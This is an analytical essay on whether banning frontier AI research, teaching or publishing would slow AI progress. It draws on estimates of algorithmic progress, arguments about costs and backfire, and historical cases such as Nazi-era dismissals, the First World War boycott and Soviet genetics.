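*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs in small training experiments and found that the advantage of the newer ones depends on the size of the training run. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time, accounts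 for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 computing levels.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the group behind many of these estimates, puts the result at 2.23-fold a year for runs of $10^{23}$ FLOP. But the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so this figure relies on a very long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a cap on training runs would itself prevent some of the progress that the other studies measured, because developers could no longer scale up the designs that benefit most. The fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP would then take longer than the simple formula suggests.

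Epoch AI also suspects that better data produced most of the improvement. Companies have spent billions on filtering data, writing new examples and building practice tasks for their models. The treaty's definition of frontier methods does include choosing and generating data. But a lot of data work is ordinary labour by people who wouldn't think of themselves as AI researchers, and a ban on publishing new algorithms would barely affect it.

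In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) focused mainly on the computing power needed to run AI systems, which determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. He combined one estimate of how quickly AI systems become more efficient to run with three estimates for training, and got an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Years from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP |
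|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, at $10^{23}$ FLOP | 2.2-fold | 5.7 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running AI systems, pooled with training | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training, on a combined benchmark scale | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2.0 |
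| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 |

The last column assumes that each rate applies to training and stays constant. The estimates are not fully independent, because several use Epoch AI's figures for how much computation each model took. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's earlier figure for training with a fourfold guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate from the prices of open models. The three are close, but the last measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

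Frontier training progress seems most likely to be two- to tenfold a year. At that rate, without limits on research, the treaty's margin between $10^{24}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP would last two to seven years, far less than the decades MIRI wants.

### How much research a ban would have to stop

To get the 25 years, a ban would have to reduce algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year. Gains from better algorithms multiply, so these rates should be compared by their logarithms, and $\ln 1.2$ is about a sixth of $\ln 3$. If progress were proportional to the amount of research, the ban would have to stop 83% of research. If progress without the ban were tenfold a year, it would have to stop 92%.

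The true figures are probably higher. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing half of them would reduce progress by less than half. Tadepalli allows for this in his model of AI research. If, for example, progress depends on the square root of the amount of research, the ban would have to stop about 97% of research if progress would otherwise be threefold, and 99.4% if it would be tenfold.

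The 99.9% deterrence figure from If Anyone Builds It therefore matters a great deal. If it were right, and the people deterred were typical researchers, the ban would slow progress enough even under the square-root assumption. If the law stopped only 90% of research, threefold progress would slow to about 1.4-fold, and the margin would last 13 years instead of 25. But no survey, historical case or other measurement supports the 99.9% figure.

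Some of the reasoning behind a narrow ban is plausible. The site argues that anyone who continued the banned research would lose most of their funding. Scher and colleagues estimate from the contributor lists of six leading AI models that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they think only hundreds of these are critical to frontier development. Tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI, but a narrow ban could ignore nearly all of them. Scher and colleagues would also pay researchers to move to other work, as Western governments did with Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. It is a separate question whether inspectors could catch researchers who refused to stop.

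If those who carried on included twenty of the most capable researchers, working for a government outside the treaty, progress would slow much less than you would expect from the 99.9% figure.

The limits on training runs would also make illegal research harder. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Underground researchers without a large cluster could not tell which of their ideas would fail at large scale. But they could still test an algorithm designed for a few chips, which is the kind of discovery MIRI most wants to prevent.

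## The case against: costs, lost safety work and backfire

Even a ban that slowed AI would have drawbacks and might make AI more dangerous. Some of these objections apply only to a broad ban, while others also apply to MIRI's narrow one.

### The same mathematics in medicine and weather forecasting

Doctors often estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack with a statistical method called logistic regression. It multiplies risk factors such as age and blood pressure by weights, adds them up into a score $s$, and turns the score into a probability:

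$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 2 gives 0.88. The attention example produced the same number from scores of 2 and 0, because softmax reduces to this formula for two options when one scores zero. A statistician can also find the weights by gradient descent, as in the apple example. The derivative of the usual error measure is $(p - y)x$, where $x$ is the risk factor and $y$ is 1 if the patient had a heart attack and 0 if not. Textbooks on medical statistics and on machine learning both teach this, so lawmakers writing a broad ban would have to decide which textbooks could still include it.

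The data assimilation course at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shows how hard that would be. To estimate the current state of the atmosphere, forecasters start from a guess, run their weather model forward several hours and compare the result with observations. Then they work backwards through the model with the chain rule to find how each number in the guess contributed to the error. They call this the adjoint method, and it is the same calculation as backpropagation. Oceanographers use it to reconstruct currents for climate research, and engineers use it to shape aircraft wings.

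If a law banned backpropagation but allowed the adjoint method, anyone who had taken the course could soon work out the banned version. Banning both would damage weather forecasting. Legislators could instead ban teaching the method only for training neural networks, which would leave most of the course intact. But since 2025 the centre has run a machine-learned forecasting model alongside its traditional one, and a broad ban would stop its staff from explaining that model to new colleagues. Biologists would have the same trouble with AlphaFold, which uses attention to predict the shapes of proteins.

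The narrow ban would permit all of this, because it leaves established methods alone and exempts specific applications, but it would be harder to apply to new work. *U-Net*, a 2015 paper by Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox, described a neural network that traces the outlines of cells in microscope images. In 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion used a version of the same network. A committee applying MIRI's rules in 2015 would probably have decided that a paper on cell biology did not advance general capabilities.

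That mistake might not have mattered, since a better image generator is not obviously a step towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be "as narrow as possible". Their treaty would let officials reclassify a line of research later, but nobody could withdraw a paper that thousands had already read. MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how inspectors could check compliance, takes no position on where the boundary should lie. Until somebody draws that boundary, hospitals and universities can't tell which projects they would lose, and cautious lawyers might stop more of them than the treaty requires.

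Supporters of a broad ban can answer that losing some medical research is better than extinction. That is a good argument for drastic action, but it justifies the broad ban over the narrow one only if closing ordinary courses would add enough delay to be worth the damage.

### Who would be left to check the companies

If a government banned teaching and publishing but let AI companies keep operating, the companies would keep their staff, internal documents and computers. They could also train recruits privately, although it is unclear how well that would work. Independent auditors, university critics and regulators depend much more than the companies do on open courses and published papers.

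Governments have few experts. Companies and universities hired all but nine of the 442 new AI doctorate holders who took known jobs in North America in 2024. Suppose that after a ban, government auditors lost 10% of their staff each year, while a company paid well enough to lose only 5%. With no newcomers to the field, after ten years the auditors would have about 35% of their original staff and the company about 60%. The gap would widen if the company hired the auditors' best people, or if the armed forces exempted their own laboratories.

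This is a strong objection to a ban on teaching and publishing alone. It is weaker against the 2024 commenter's full package, which would also close the labs, leaving no companies to audit. But police and courts would still need people who could tell a forbidden machine learning lecture from a permitted statistics lecture, and nobody would be allowed to train them.

MIRI's treaty would need even more experts for its inspections and its research committee, but they could come from the courses it would still allow.

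The narrow ban is more open to the objection that it would hinder safety research. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post about the plan in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that research on safety and research on capabilities overlap heavily, and gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Soares wrote in April 2023 that he supported interpretability research, but that researchers should keep it private if it could significantly advance capabilities. The post's author asks whether the publication ban would cover such work, and fears that it could slow safety research by orders of magnitude, leaving an illegal laboratory to build superintelligence without the latest safety findings.

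One commenter, who seems to work with MIRI, replied that the ban would mostly cover architectures, algorithms and hardware, so much safety research could stay public. The rest could continue in secret, as military research does. The commenter expected that getting access would be about as hard as qualifying to work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Some of the work would continue in secret, but with far fewer people. The United States generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and most of its new computing PhDs are temporary visa holders. Outsiders also couldn't check the results, which matters because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work. If the ban weakened alignment research, the ban would have to last longer. The treaty's drafters could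 reduce this risk by listing which kinds of safety research would stay public.

### Secret projects and a different winner

The same LessWrong post argues that a ban could change who builds superintelligence without preventing it. Its author thinks underground AI organisations already exist but have little chance of beating the leading companies. If a ban removed those companies, the underground groups would have a better chance, and they might be more reckless.

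This worries people more if they think disaster is likely but avoidable. Let $p$ be the chance of disaster without a ban, $f$ the chance that the ban fails and a secret project builds superintelligence, and $q$ the chance of disaster if that happens. If a ban that holds removes the danger completely, the ban reduces the total risk when

$$f < \frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose a secret project would be very dangerous, with $q$ at 95%. Someone who puts $p$ at 90% should favour the ban unless its chance of failing is above 95%. That limit falls to 53% if $p$ is 50%, and to 11% if $p$ is 10%. But if the secret project would only double a 10% risk, the ban would be worthwhile as long as it was more likely to hold than to fail. So opponents need to show both that a ban might fail and that a secret winner would be much worse than the present companies.

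The commenter who seems to work with MIRI accepted part of this. The commenter thought a ban would make secret projects rarer, because they would struggle to gather resources, but that a badly designed ban might make any remaining project more likely to win. The commenter and the post's author mostly disagreed about how hard superintelligence is to build. The author thinks it is relatively easy, and that small groups could use freely available language models as components. The commenter expects it to need a lot of resources for now, in which case a ban could plausibly work.

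A narrow ban with chip limits would clearly hinder secret research more than a broad ban without them. Under MIRI's treaty, a secret group would have to find computing power as well as ideas. If a law banned only teaching and publishing, the group could still rent a data centre.

States could cheat too. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten predicted that the United States and China would both sign a treaty on large data centres and then build hidden ones. Another replied that the two countries would find it very hard to hide them from each other's secret services. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that some governments might go ahead anyway, and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement modelled partly on weapons treaties.

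A government might also start a secret project because it assumes its rivals have one. According to the commenter on the LessWrong post, MIRI says governments should not race on this assumption, but some other advocates of a moratorium say they should. If governments followed the latter advice, the race would continue with less public scrutiny than now.

Another participant suggested merging the companies into an international project that anyone could send ideas to. It would publish evaluations of what its systems can do, but keep discussions of their design secret. That would give some researchers a legal alternative to going underground. The post's author replied that others would refuse to join because they distrusted the project or wanted control for themselves.

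### A rush before the ban

Parliaments pass laws slowly and treaties take longer, so companies would see a ban coming. The post's author thinks many of them would consider a ban as bad as losing to a competitor, and would hurry to finish their work before it took effect. Under a publication ban, university researchers would have a similar reason to publish everything they had before the deadline.

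A moderate rush could use up a substantial part of what a narrow ban gains. Suppose developers had two years' warning and raised algorithmic progress from threefold to fivefold a year. Training would be 25 times as efficient when the ban began, instead of nine times. If the ban then cut progress to 1.2-fold a year, the extra efficiency would equal 5.6 years of progress at that pace, more than a fifth of the 25 years the treaty's margin would last. Negotiators could compensate by setting lower limits, but they would have to notice the rush in time.

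The commenter doubted that a looming ban would make companies race any harder than they already do when a competitor is close to winning. Some reckless work might happen earlier, but it would do less harm because the systems would be weaker. Companies might even become more careful, to show that they could regulate themselves and didn't need a ban.

Both reactions are plausible, and which is more common probably depends on how close the companies think they are to their goal. A company that expected to need two more years would have strong reason to hurry, while one that expected to need ten would gain little from a two-year sprint and might prefer to look responsible.

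### The officials who said mathematics could be classified

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and are prominent opponents of AI regulation, say they have heard American officials defend restrictions on the mathematics itself. They met Biden administration officials in May 2024, and Andreessen described the meetings that December in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He recalled objecting that nobody could restrict the mathematics behind AI because it was already public. In his account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, that research in them had stalled, and that the government could do the same to this mathematics.

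Horowitz told the story slightly differently in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He had argued that AI is mathematics, so regulating models means outlawing some mathematics or limiting how much of it people may do. An official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz was shocked. He thinks the secrecy failed, because the Soviet Union still obtained the bomb's design, and he wonders whether it also hid ideas that physicists could use today.

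In this version, Horowitz raised the subject himself, and the official claimed a power but announced no plan to use it. Neither account describes a proposal to close university courses.

No official has publicly confirmed the exchange, and there seems to be no published denial. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how they would remember the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were much milder.

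Others have disputed different parts of Andreessen's account. He had said that officials wanted only a few large companies to build AI. According to TechCrunch, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had been in meetings with the administration and had never heard anything of the kind. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone, and that Andreessen had urged him to consider the benefits of other countries using American AI. Neither Altman nor Sullivan addressed the remark about mathematics.

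The story circulated again in March 2026, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called it "True", according to the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks had not served in the Biden administration, so his comment adds little evidence for the story.

Andreessen and Horowitz both invest in AI start-ups, so they had financial reasons to oppose regulation. Andreessen was also an early investor in The Free Press. Their accounts agree well enough that some official probably did say something like this, but they are much weaker evidence that the government ever intended to do it.

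### Freedom of inquiry and state power

Horowitz calls restricting knowledge "a very dangerous idea in general". Researchers find mistakes by reading and criticising each other's work, and citizens need some technical knowledge to challenge the systems that governments and companies use on them. Under a broad ban, a statistician who showed a newspaper why a bank's lending model treated women unfairly might be committing a crime. The narrow ban would allow this but would still stop scientists from discussing some discoveries. Whether courts would accept either ban depends on constitutional law.

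Others fear the powers that enforcement would give governments. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) attacks an earlier paper on halting AI, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI, as an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objects to tracking chips, building surveillance and kill switches into them, and gathering them in central data centres. A government could abuse these powers, and the post warns that the controls might do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent. This criticism concerns hardware controls, which are central to MIRI's treaty but absent from the 2024 commenter's proposal.

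*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues that states already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would not lead to totalitarianism. Governments would not be allowed to build superintelligence either. Enforcement could leave ordinary people alone if it began now, because the most advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But the page says that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years.

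Supporters of a ban can add that superintelligence itself threatens freedom, because whoever controlled it might be able to defeat any opposition. That is a serious reply to people who expect that somebody would build it soon if there were no ban.

The comparison with chemical weapons fits the narrow ban fairly well. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states from making the weapons or helping others make them, but universities still teach chemistry. A broad ban would be closer to outlawing chemistry courses. Enforcing it would also be much more intrusive. Inspectors can look for data centres, but finding private tutoring or conversations between friends would require informants or surveillance of speech.

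## What happened when fields lost their teachers, students or contacts

No government has banned the teaching of machine learning, but other sciences have abruptly lost teachers, colleagues or foreign contacts to war and dictatorship. Economists treat some of these losses as natural experiments, using the researchers who were spared to estimate what would have happened to the others without the loss.

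### Students who lost their professors

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17. When the Nazi education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing there without its Jews, he replied that there was "really none any more". Berlin, the other leading department, lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the country's 33 departments lost nobody.

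In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to measure how much good professors matter to doctoral students. His data cover 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938, including their later careers. He scored each professor by how often other researchers cited the articles they published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, and each department by its professors' average score.

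Waldinger compared how results changed at departments that lost professors and at those that didn't. Good students choose good departments, so comparing Göttingen's graduates with everyone else's would exaggerate the effect of the teaching. Suppose the share of students who published outstanding theses fell from 40% to 22% after the dismissals at one department, and from 20% to 17% at a department that lost nobody. About 3 points of the first department's decline would probably have happened anyway, so the loss of the professors would account for the other 15.

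The table shows the estimated effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical department is from the average. An equal drop in quality has the opposite effect.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24.1% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | 10 percentage points |
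| Received any citations in their career | 29.9% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11.2 | 6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at more than half the average. These students still had textbooks, libraries, lectures and other professors, but they lost close contact with the best people in their subject. The results are therefore good evidence that researchers learn a lot of tacit knowledge from their supervisors. If a ban closed doctoral programmes in machine learning, students probably could not make up the loss with old textbooks and recorded lectures.

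The results are weaker evidence of how many researchers a country trains, partly because the data leave out students who gave up before finishing. Professorships that Göttingen students missed may also have gone to people from other universities, in which case German mathematics as a whole lost less than the individual figures suggest.

The Nazi government's limit on student numbers was also a weak test, because it allowed 15,000 new students across all subjects in the summer of 1934 and only 11,774 enrolled. Graduate unemployment and the low birth rate during the First World War had already reduced demand.

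### Colleagues, co-authors and laboratories

Established researchers coped much better than students. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs but lost colleagues with those in unaffected departments. It found no significant fall in the output of those who had lost colleagues, even when the colleagues had worked in the same branch of the subject.

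Co-authors were the exception, as losing one of average quality reduced a typical researcher's output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. (Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for Waldinger to test this.) Researchers who had not written anything with the dismissed co-author in the previous four years were no less productive afterwards. Researchers who lost an excellent co-author also published less work outside that partnership. Waldinger cites a study that also found a decline among life scientists whose prolific co-authors had died.

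Machine learning papers typically have several authors, so breaking up research teams could do a lot of damage. A ban on teaching would not break up existing teams. Judging by the German results, losing lecturers would hardly affect experienced researchers, and progress would slow only as the supply of new colleagues shrank.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the bombing of German universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and it later recovered. One likely reason for the difference is that leading scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that loses them also finds it harder to recruit.

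The comparison somewhat understates the relative importance of buildings, because the dismissals removed unusually productive people. In mathematics, the dismissed professors made up 18% of the total but had produced 47% of the field's recent work, weighted by citations, or about four times as much per person as those who stayed. Losing 10% of scientists chosen at random would presumably have done much less harm.

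Germany also lost more than the world did, because many of the dismissed scientists found work abroad. The largest group eventually settled in the United States. In *Persecution and Escape* (2022), Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had ties to colleagues who had left early. The early leavers mostly helped others reach the country where they themselves had settled.

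A ban on AI research in one country could start the same kind of chain. It might start more easily, because more than half of new American computing PhDs are temporary visa holders, and some of their former classmates and teachers already work abroad.

### Losing contact with foreign research

A ban on publishing would also affect trained researchers. The First World War offers a good way to measure how much they gain from reading each other's work.

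*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how the First World War separated scientists in Germany and its allies from those in Britain, France and the United States. After the war, scientists on the winning side organised a boycott of their German colleagues to punish them for supporting the war effort. They excluded German scientists from scientific associations and most international conferences, and formally ended the boycott only in 1926.

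Journals still crossed borders during the First World War, but slowly. Harvard's librarians stamped each issue when it arrived, which let researchers measure the delay. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Large international scientific congresses almost stopped, falling from 443 between 1900 and 1914 to seven between 1915 and 1918.

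Researchers soon lost track of what the other side was doing. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to domestic research. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not drop similarly, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the newer work. If they had omitted references for political reasons, they would probably have dropped the older papers too.

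To see whether this reduced their output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best research from abroad, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research at home, such as American biology. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's best work also produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

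The most obvious other ways that war disrupts science don't explain the results. The results hold when the researchers leave out chemists, who did most of the weapons work, and when they allow for anything that affected all scientists on one side in a given year. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate.

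Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research, measured by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others. This favours a narrow ban over a broad one. If most of the benefit of reading comes from a few outstanding papers, a government could get much of the slowdown by restricting frontier findings but not textbooks.

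A 30% fall is smaller than supporters of a ban might hope for. In the earlier model of researcher numbers, a fall of that size would take about seven years without newcomers, assuming 5% of researchers leave each year. If AI algorithms improve threefold a year, slowing that progress by 30% would still leave an annual improvement of about 2.2-fold. The margin between MIRI's two FLOP limits would then last six years instead of 4.2. For it to last 25 years, progress would have to slow by 83%.

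A strict ban on communication could slow research more than the boycott did. During the boycott, foreign journals still arrived eventually, and American biochemists could freely read each other's work, meet and argue. But the effect of a ban could also be smaller, because the 30% figure applies to the scientists who had depended most on the other side, and colleagues inside a large AI company could still share ideas.

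Soviet mathematics shows how well a closed community can do. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* describes how the Soviet state isolated its mathematicians, with varying strictness, from 1922 to 1992. The authorities opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematicians needed permission to publish or to speak at foreign conferences. In 1936, a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals. His colleagues then published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian.

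Soviet mathematicians nevertheless did outstanding work, and one of them later described the years from 1955 to 1970 as a golden age. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that attracted some of the country's best young minds for four decades, including Vladimir Arnold, a teenage prodigy. Isolation had a more obvious effect on which subjects Soviet mathematicians chose than on the quality of their work. In the late 1980s, they published 40% more papers than American mathematicians on integral equations, but only 6% as many on statistics.

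If a government stopped AI researchers from publishing but let large groups keep working and training recruits, those groups probably would not stagnate, but they might develop in different directions from each other.

### When more mathematicians arrived

If losing researchers slows progress, gaining them should speed it up. Borjas and Doran were able to test this after the Soviet Union ended. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary of the paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation.

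The Soviet mathematicians who arrived were strong in some fields and almost absent from others. This let Borjas and Doran compare American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet research to those whose work did not. Almost nobody had foreseen the Soviet collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with this competition in mind.

Some American mathematicians were delighted at first. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that meeting the Soviet visitors had "been fantastic". But over the following years, Americans whose fields overlapped with the Soviets' published less than their earlier records predicted and became less likely to write a major paper. The weaker ones more often moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they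 greatly increased the total amount of mathematics.

Students who worked with a Soviet émigré were more productive over their careers than other students at the same university, which fits Waldinger's finding that good supervisors matter. But students whose American supervisors worked in the Soviet-dominated fields did worse, and their losses were larger than the first group's gains.

Borjas and Doran attribute this to crowding. Universities had a limited number of posts, journals had limited space, and readers had limited attention, so a brilliant newcomer could displace someone already in the field. If this also works in reverse, removing some researchers would open up posts for others, and total output would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of researchers.

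This result may be compatible with the lasting damage in Germany, although the two seem at odds. In Germany, many posts stayed empty for years. A university could replace a dismissed professor only if that person gave up their pension, because the state did not want to pay both the pension and a new salary. In the United States, the posts existed and the newcomers competed for them.

A teaching ban that left AI companies open would preserve the jobs there, and the companies could try to fill them with physicists, engineers or people trained abroad. Closing the laboratories would also remove the jobs, so there is good reason to expect a much larger effect.

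Crowding is probably weaker in machine learning, which has been growing quickly, than it was in American mathematics in the 1990s. But machine learning researchers compete for time on expensive chips. If a shortage of chips limits their experiments, losing some researchers would leave more computing power for the rest.

### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

Soviet genetics is a closer parallel to a broad ban, because the state suppressed the subject itself. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Soviet Union had some of the world's leading geneticists. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had Stalin's support, denied that genes existed and claimed that plants could inherit changes caused by their surroundings. His best-known opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee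 had approved his report.

Officials then removed genetics from universities and schools. Lecturers could no longer teach Mendel's laws of inheritance or explain how chromosomes carry genes, and had to present Lysenko's theories as true. Ministries withdrew textbooks, closed laboratories and dismissed geneticists who would not recant. A similar policy for machine learning would go further than the 2024 commenter's proposal. It would forbid lecturers to explain backpropagation and require them to teach that it doesn't work.

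The ban lasted about 17 years, though it weakened after Stalin died in 1953. Some physicists sheltered geneticists in their institutes, where Lysenko had little influence, and the Academy of Sciences opened an institute for cytology and genetics in Novosibirsk in 1957. But Nikita Khrushchev continued to support Lysenko, and genetics teaching was fully restored only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Lysenko lost the directorship of his institute the next year.

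The recovery is hard to date exactly. Older geneticists who had trained before 1948 could restart courses fairly quickly, but a student who took one in 1965 would not have become an independent researcher until the early 1970s. That puts the total interruption at roughly 25 years. A longer ban would have been much harder to reverse. If 5% of researchers leave a field each year, just over 40% of the original group are still active after 17 years, but only about 13% after 40 years.

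Meanwhile, genetics advanced rapidly in other countries. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, five years after Lysenko's victory. In 1961, the American biochemist Marshall Nirenberg announced the first decoded "word" of the genetic code at a congress in Moscow. By 1966 biologists had worked out the rest of the code, and by 1973 they could transfer genes between organisms. Soviet geneticists might have made some of these discoveries sooner, but their absence did not stop researchers elsewhere.

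Soviet genetics gives a weaker measurement than the other cases. There is no good comparison group, and the government arrested geneticists as well as silencing them, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the teaching ban. Soviet mathematics is a rough comparison. The state isolated both subjects from the West, but mathematics kept its teachers and flourished, while genetics lost them and fell far behind. This suggests that a country's science can survive losing foreign contact more easily than losing its own teachers.

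### How far this applies to machine learning

All these shocks were national or divided the world into blocs, and science continued elsewhere. If only one country banned AI research, other countries would probably make the discoveries, as happened in genetics. A ban that also applied in the other leading AI countries would leave researchers few places to move to, so it could slow the field more than any of these cases suggest. But that is a judgement about how people would respond, since none of the studies covered a science that lost its teachers or its journals everywhere at once.

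The effect on a field also depends on which people leave. The Nazi government removed people for their ancestry or politics, and they happened to include some of the best mathematicians in the world. A law against AI research would mostly remove people willing to obey it, and the most capable researchers might not be among them.

The studies mostly count papers, citations and careers, which may be a poor guide to how fast AI systems improve. One design, the transformer, contributed as much as nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A field that published 30% fewer papers might miss the next such design or might find it just as soon. The average effect over many years is easier to predict than the date of a single discovery, but that date matters a great deal to people who fear superintelligence.

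A teaching ban would also take effect slowly. The doctoral students Waldinger studied were already close to becoming researchers, yet the full effect on their careers took decades to appear. A ban on undergraduate courses would take even longer to show results. A ban on exchange could work sooner. It took the First World War to break down contact between scientists on the two sides, but this happened within a few years.

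The largest difference between these cases and AI is probably equipment. A mathematician who lost a post in Göttingen could continue in New York with paper, a library and a few good colleagues, and the laboratories bombed in the 1940s were cheap compared with a modern data centre. Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings may therefore not hold for AI. A dismissed machine learning researcher without access to thousands of chips may be unable to test an idea at full scale, and a company that keeps its chips may be able to use them to make up for some of its lost staff.

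## Whether computing power or AI systems could replace missing researchers

A company short of researchers could buy more chips or have AI systems do some of the work. Economists call this *substitution*. If either were a good enough substitute, cutting the supply of researchers would hardly slow AI progress, even if everyone obeyed the ban.

More chips would let the remaining researchers run more and larger experiments, but somebody would still have to think of them. An AI system that could also think of experiments would come much closer to replacing a researcher.

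### How substitution works

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like aircraft and pilots. An airline with more aircraft than its pilots can fly has to leave some on the ground. The higher the elasticity, the better extra chips can make up for missing researchers.

A standard formula gives research output $Y$ from computing power $K$ and the number of researchers $L$, each measured as a multiple of its present level. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is

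$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$.

Suppose a ban halves the number of researchers while computing power grows tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, then $\rho = -1$ and output is $1/(0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 2) = 0.95$ times its old level. Output would be 2.2 times its old level at an elasticity of 1, and 3.7 times at an elasticity of 2.

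The extra chips would have arrived without the ban too, and all the researchers would have been there to use them, so opponents of a ban would be wrong to take the last two figures as evidence that it would fail. The last column of the table shows how much lower output would be with the ban than without it.

| Elasticity | Half the researchers, same computing power | Half the researchers, tenfold computing power | All the researchers, tenfold computing power | Loss from the ban with tenfold computing power |
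|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 3.74 | 4.33 | 14% |

If computing power stayed the same, the elasticity would hardly matter, because the ban would reduce output by 27% to 33% in all three cases. It matters once chips become plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.5, people then become the scarce input, so losing half of them reduces output by nearly half compared with having no ban. Even unlimited computing power would only bring output back to its level before the ban.

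When the elasticity is low, however, a ban on knowledge would have the least effect if strict limits on chips were already holding research back. If computing power fell to a tenth of its present level, chips would be the scarce input, and losing half the researchers would reduce output by only 8% at an elasticity of 0.5.

Without such limits, the supply of AI chips would probably multiply long before a ban made researchers scarce. If 5% of researchers left each year and the ban kept anyone from replacing them, their number would take about 14 years to halve. The world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing fast enough to increase tenfold in about two years.

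### Estimates for AI research

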